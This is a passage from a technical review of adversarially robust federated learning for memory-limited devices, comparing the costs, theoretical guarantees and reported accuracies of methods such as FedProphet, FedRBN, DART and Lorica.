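| 7 | Convolution 13 and three linear layers | 36.1 MB | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Whole network | All | 302 MB | 7.7 | 1.7 |

On average, a PGD-10 minibatch on one module takes 1.3 times as much computation as a standard step on the whole network, compared with 7.7 times for a PGD-10 minibatch on the whole network. Thirty minibatches on one module would take an A12 phone at least 5 seconds instead of 28.

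The client still needs the earlier modules, but only for one forward pass per minibatch, and it can load them one at a time. Their weights total at most about 60 MB, which the A12 can read in 0.04 seconds. This adds about a second to a round, whereas memory swapping for PGD-10 on the whole network would add 106 seconds.

These savings apply to each turn, but not necessarily to the whole training run. Tang and colleagues allowed up to 500 rounds per module, or 3,500 in total, compared with 500 for end-to-end training. If FedProphet used all its rounds and every client trained one module at a time, the total computation would be slightly higher than for end-to-end training. For a phone that trains once, the length of its own turn matters more than this total.

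### From robust modules to a robust network

The first module takes in images, so the client perturbs them in the usual way, with a budget of 8/255. For later modules, the client perturbs the features from the previous module. A real attacker can change only the image, but a small change there can grow as it passes through the layers.

Tang and colleagues show that the whole network is robust if every module except the last limits how far its output moves under an attack on its input, and each following module is trained against changes of that size.

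Robustness at a module's own exit doesn't guarantee the first condition. The exit computes one score per class, and some changes to the features cancel out in every score. Such a change can be very large without affecting the exit's loss, yet the next module may react to it. Penalising the change directly would take too much memory, so FedProphet adds a term to the module's loss:

(μ/2) · ‖z‖²

Here z stands for the features that the module outputs. The term makes the loss strongly convex in z, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. A large change in the features then can't leave the loss unaffected. If the attack raises the exit's loss by at most c, and the loss has a gradient of length g at the original features, the change Δz satisfies

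‖Δz‖ ≤ g/μ + √( 2c/μ + g²/μ² )

Suppose g is 0.3 and c is 0.08. With μ = 1, the features can move by at most 0.3 + √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.8. With μ = 10⁻⁵, the value Tang and colleagues used, the limit is about 60,000, which is too large to be useful.

Their experiments also suggest that the term does little at this setting. Raising μ from 0 to 10⁻⁵ improved robust accuracy only slightly, and values of 10⁻⁴ or more could make training diverge. Tang and colleagues argue that the effect is small because a linear exit with the cross-entropy loss is already strongly convex near most inputs. This can't be true in every direction, because ten class scores depend on at most ten independent directions, and a module outputs thousands of features. The theory therefore motivates the design but doesn't guarantee a robust network in practice.

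Separate exits cause another problem. A module may learn features that suit its own exit but not the rest of the network. Tang and colleagues call this objective inconsistency and measure it by the difference between two gradients of the module's weights w, one from the exit's loss and one from the full network's loss. They show that this difference is at most

‖∂z/∂w‖ · √( 2 (c₁ + c₂)(β₁ + β₂) )

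where c₁ and c₂ limit how much a change in z can raise the two losses, and β₁ and β₂ limit how quickly their gradients change. If neither loss reacts much to changed features, both gradients are small and can't differ by much. Adversarial training lowers c₁ and c₂, so it should also make the modules fit together better.

### Two controls on the server

**Adaptive perturbation adjustment** sets the attack's perturbation budget for each module after the first. When a module is finished, clients measure how far attacks move its features, and the server multiplies the average by a factor α to get the next module's budget. It uses the average because perturbations as large as the maximum movement can sharply lower accuracy or make training diverge, although the maximum would be closer to the theory.

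The factor α starts low, for example at 0.3, and changes with the ratio of clean to robust accuracy. Suppose the previous module finished with 70% clean and 50% robust accuracy, a ratio of 1.4. If the current module has 75% and 50%, its ratio is 1.5, which is more than 5% above 1.4, so the server raises α by 0.1 to strengthen the attack. If the ratio falls more than 5% below 1.4, the server lowers α by 0.1. Clients have to report both accuracies each round, so they also have to attack some validation images.

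**Differentiated module assignment** gives stronger clients several modules to train together, which brings their loss closer to that of the whole network. The modules must fit in the client's memory, and training them must take no longer than the slowest client takes to train one.

In the first stage with VGG16, for example, the slowest client trains only module 1, which takes 2.6 billion operations per forward pass. A client six times as fast can handle 15.6 billion in the same time. Modules 1 to 3 together take 13.5 billion, so this client can train all three if it has roughly 150 MB free.

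### Results in simulation

Tang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 among 100 clients, with most of each client's images coming from a fifth of the classes. Ten clients took part in each round. All the methods in the table used PGD-10 wherever clients trained adversarially, and robust accuracy was measured under PGD-20.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, robust |
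|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, with swapping | 79.74% | 56.76% | 46.56% | 19.76% |
| FedProphet | 77.79% | 59.22% | 45.04% | 19.74% |
| FedRolex | 67.14% | 54.13% | 30.18% | 11.78% |
| FedDF | 47.77% | 24.88% | 6.74% | 4.83% |
| FedRBN | 84.81% | 42.88% | 78.38% | 3.14% |

FedProphet came close to end-to-end training on both datasets. In FedRolex, each client trains a version of the network with some filters left out of each layer. On CIFAR-10, this did no better than training a small network from the start. In FedDF, clients train networks of different sizes, and the server uses public images to train the large network to imitate the clients' networks. FedRBN lets clients without enough memory train without generating adversarial examples.

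In a harder test that drew weak devices more often, FedProphet's robust accuracy stayed at 59.51% on CIFAR-10 but fell to 14.93% on Caltech-256, almost five points below end-to-end training. Tang and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they claim comparable robustness in all settings.

The CIFAR-10 figures are surprisingly high for federated training on uneven data. The end-to-end model reached 55.01% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% for averaged PGD training in Pan and Yao's centralised benchmark. In FADE's tests, which divided the data in a similar way, end-to-end training reached only 33.27% under PGD-10. The results are more useful for comparing methods within this experiment than for predicting how robust a real system would be.

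FedProphet also trained 1.9 to 10.8 times as fast. The times for end-to-end training below come from multiplying FedProphet's times by the reported speed-ups:

| Data | Devices | FedProphet | End-to-end | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Balanced | 26 hours | 61 hours | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mostly weak | 50 hours | 95 hours | 1.9 |
| Caltech-256 | Balanced | 10 hours | 108 hours | 10.8 |
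| Caltech-256 | Mostly weak | 17 hours | 133 hours | 7.7 |

These simulated times include computation and swapping but not communication. Most of the advantage comes from avoiding swapping, so it would shrink if the end-to-end program used lighter attack passes.

### How much depends on stronger devices

Tang and colleagues also tested FedProphet without each of the two controls. These are the results with balanced devices:

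| Controls in use | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 77.79% | 59.22% | 45.04% | 19.74% |
| Module assignment only | 79.04% | 56.98% | 59.99% | 10.80% |
| Perturbation adjustment only | 71.66% | 57.18% | 14.67% | 7.93% |
| Neither | 71.68% | 57.34% | 25.17% | 4.38% |

Without perturbation adjustment, the attacks were too weak, especially on Caltech-256, where clean accuracy rose by 15 points and robust accuracy fell by 9.

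Without module assignment, every client trained one module at a time, as it would if all the devices were weak. This lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by six points and robust accuracy by two. On Caltech-256, the model misclassified 85% of clean images. FedProphet's success with large images therefore depends on having some clients that can train several modules together. The simulated pools, which were mostly graphics cards, had many such clients. A pool of only phones might do worse, although a recent phone with several gigabytes of free memory could train more than one module.

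In other respects FedProphet suits phones well. A client keeps nothing between rounds, and the computation in each turn is modest even with PGD-10. A single-step attack would reduce it further, to about 0.4 times that of a standard step on the whole network. Tang and colleagues left combining FADE with fast attacks to future work, and they used PGD-10 again in FedProphet. It is unclear whether single-step attacks on features would cause catastrophic overfitting. If they did so in one module and the server then fixed its weights, later modules would be trained on its vulnerable features.

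### Adversarial training on stronger clients only

A simpler plan is to let the clients that can afford adversarial training do it and have the rest train normally. Tang and colleagues tested this for FADE with a fixed 20% of clients running attacks:

| Clients running attacks | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.73% | 33.27% | 78.39% | 66.93% |
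| 20% | 74.77% | 19.22% | 83.83% | 48.61% |

Robust accuracy fell by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on Fashion-MNIST, while clean accuracy rose. Presumably, the other 80% of clients kept moving the shared weights towards features that are useful on ordinary images but easy to attack.

*Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced FedRBN, a method meant to pass robustness from stronger to weaker clients through batch normalisation. Adversarial images look almost the same as clean ones but produce different means and variances inside the network, so FedRBN gives each normalisation layer a separate set of statistics for each kind of image. Clients that generate adversarial images can compute both sets, and clients that don't generate them borrow the adversarial set from stronger clients.

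FedRBN borrows statistics mainly from clients with similar data. It measures similarity by the cosine between two clients' clean statistics, averaged over the layers, and gives a stronger client with similarity s a weight proportional to e^(s/0.01). If two stronger clients have similarities of 0.98 and 0.95, the first gets a weight of 95% and the second 5%. One set of means and variances for the 4,224 channels in VGG16's convolutional layers takes up only 34 kB.

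The weaker client then trains on clean images with the loss

(1 − λ) · CE( f(x; clean statistics), y ) + λ · CE( f(x; borrowed statistics), y )

It keeps the borrowed statistics fixed so that clean images don't overwrite them. The second term adapts the other weights to these statistics without an attack. As written, the loss needs two passes through the network, so it takes about twice the computation of standard training, far less than PGD-10. The method doesn't reduce peak memory, though, so a phone that can't fit the model in memory still has to swap.

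### Why FedRBN's results vary so much

Hong and colleagues tested FedRBN on digits from five datasets, divided among 50 clients. When 20% of the clients did adversarial training, robust accuracy was only about six points below the 62% reached by the best method that had all clients do it.

The FADE experiments also included FedRBN. In these runs, clients kept their own normalisation layers, and the tests used a different division of the data, so the figures aren't comparable with those above:

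| Training | CIFAR-10, robust | Fashion-MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|
| All clients run attacks | 57.28% | 82.92% |
| 20% run attacks | 16.51% | 16.02% |
| 20% run attacks, with FedRBN | 53.08% | 62.14% |
| FADE | 59.12% | 81.24% |

FedRBN recovered most of the lost robustness on both datasets, though the Fashion-MNIST result varied by several points between runs.

It did much worse in FedProphet's tests. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.82% on CIFAR-10, 15 points below end-to-end training, and 0% on Caltech-256. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of clients able to run attacks. But by their memory figures, about a third of clients could train the whole network in the balanced setting, and the share was nearly the same for both datasets, so a shortage of strong clients doesn't explain why the result was so much worse on Caltech-256.

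The way the data differed between clients may have mattered more. Hong and colleagues designed FedRBN for clients that have the same classes but different-looking images, such as handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. In FedProphet's tests, clients had different classes. Even for the differences FedRBN was designed to handle, Hong and colleagues found that borrowed statistics separated the classes less well than a client's own when no stronger client had similar images.

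If the clients are phones, the stronger ones would mostly be expensive recent phones, so the adversarial statistics would come from their owners' photos. The weighting also requires comparing individual clients' statistics, which is hard to combine with secure aggregation.

### Robust training on the server

The server has far more computing power than any phone, but it doesn't have the clients' data. In *DART*, the server uses unlabeled public images instead. Clients train normally and do no extra work, and from time to time the server trains the averaged model to be more robust before sending it out again.

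The server makes two copies of the model, a fixed teacher and a student. For each public image, it produces two altered versions with random changes such as rotation, shearing and fewer brightness levels. It then trains the student with the loss

KL( teacher's output ‖ student's output ) + 10 · JS( student's outputs on the three versions )

The first term keeps the student's predictions close to the teacher's, which preserves what the model learned from the clients. The second measures how much the student's predictions differ between the original and altered images. Both terms are needed. Without the first term, clean accuracy fell from 92% to 19% in one test, and without the second, robustness hardly improved.

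The aim was robustness to common corruptions, such as noise, blur and bad weather, not to adversarial examples. The experiments used 100 clients with CIFAR-10 images, ten of which took part in each round, and the server used images from CIFAR-100. On average, accuracy on corrupted images rose by 4.2 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.8, though these averages leave out the most uneven data. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images, with FedAugMix as a comparison in which clients do the robust training themselves:

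| Clients' data | Federated averaging | With DART | FedProx | With DART | FedAugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | 70.5% | 77.4% | 72.7% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Uneven | 65.6% | 68.4% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 76.6% |
| Very uneven | 37.1% | 32.9% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 37.5% |

FedAugMix was more robust except on very uneven data, but each client needed 2.6 times as much time and memory as with standard training. On the most uneven data, DART made the model from federated averaging worse, perhaps because the teacher was so inaccurate. Results varied widely between runs in that setting.

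The server could in principle run PGD on its public images instead of altering them at random. It wouldn't need labels, because the attack could maximize the change in the model's output, as TRADES does. But DART's results give little indication of how well this would work. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave almost no protection against FGSM.

Further rounds of ordinary training on the phones might also undo the robustness, as the experiment with 20% of clients suggests. The server could avoid this by doing the robust training after the last round. Applying DART once at the end worked nearly as well as applying it repeatedly. It is harder to know whether robustness learned on public images would carry over to people's own photos.

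### Small adapters on a large model

A client can also start from a large pre-trained model and train only a small addition to it. *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this for vision transformers, using LoRA-FA, a form of low-rank adaptation.

For an input x, LoRA-FA adds x·A·B to the output of a frozen layer, where A and B are narrow matrices. It also freezes A and trains only B, so it needs to store only x·A to compute the gradient of B. In ViT-B, a transformer with 85 million parameters, x has 768 values for each image patch, while x·A has only four at rank 4, the rank that worked best in Lorica's tests.

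Clients attack their images with PGD, train the adapters and a classifier, and upload only the adapters, each keeping its own classifier. The server averages the adapters, giving less weight to unusual ones and leaving out the most extreme, which may come from malicious clients. At the end, each client retrains a few layers on clean images to recover some clean accuracy.

Qi and colleagues measured the costs on real hardware. The times here are for a Jetson AGX Orin board, and "full" means adversarial training of the whole model:

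| Model | Memory, full | Memory, Lorica | Minutes per epoch, full | Minutes per epoch, Lorica | Upload, full | Upload, Lorica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T (7 million parameters) | 1.04 GB | 0.63 GB | 16.5 | 12.8 | 1.2 s | 0.8 s |
| ViT-B (85 million) | 4.86 GB | 2.73 GB | 18.8 | 13.3 | 13.8 s | 0.7 s |
| ViT-L (292 million) | 11.43 GB | 5.37 GB | 40.2 | 23.0 | 48.2 s | 0.9 s |

Lorica reduced memory by 39% to 53% and training time by 22% to 43%. The time saving is larger than expected from the amount of computation in PGD-10. The attack still has to pass gradients through the frozen layers, so freezing them reduces the computation only from the equivalent of 23 forward passes to about 22. If full training also computed unnecessary weight gradients during the attack, its total would be 33, and the saving would be about a third. Full training that skipped those gradients might therefore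 be almost as fast as Lorica.

The smaller upload is a clearer advantage. At 1 MB per second, a phone would need almost six minutes to upload all of ViT-B and about four seconds to upload its adapters. But the phone would first have to download the pre-trained model, which is about 340 MB, unless it already had the model for another purpose.

An epoch on the Orin took at least 13 minutes even with Lorica, and each client made five local passes per round. If an epoch covered one client's share of CIFAR-10, about 3,300 images, a single pass over 200 images would take about 50 seconds. That might fit into a phone's turn only if the phone were as fast as the Orin.

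Lorica's tests had only 15 clients, and all of them trained in each of the 50 rounds, using ViT-B. A phone that trains only once would have little chance to develop a good classifier of its own, and a phone that never trains would have to get one from elsewhere.

On CIFAR-10, ViT-B reached 60.83% clean accuracy and 57.52% under PGD. The comparison with other methods is less reliable, because one baseline was, implausibly, more accurate under FGSM (45.89%) than on clean images (39.25%). The tests also didn't include AutoAttack.

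Qi and colleagues varied the strength of PGD during training but didn't try single-step attacks. Assuming strength means the number of steps, going from ten to five lowered robust accuracy from 57.52% to 54.59% and would reduce computation by about 45%. With three steps, robust accuracy was 50.66%.
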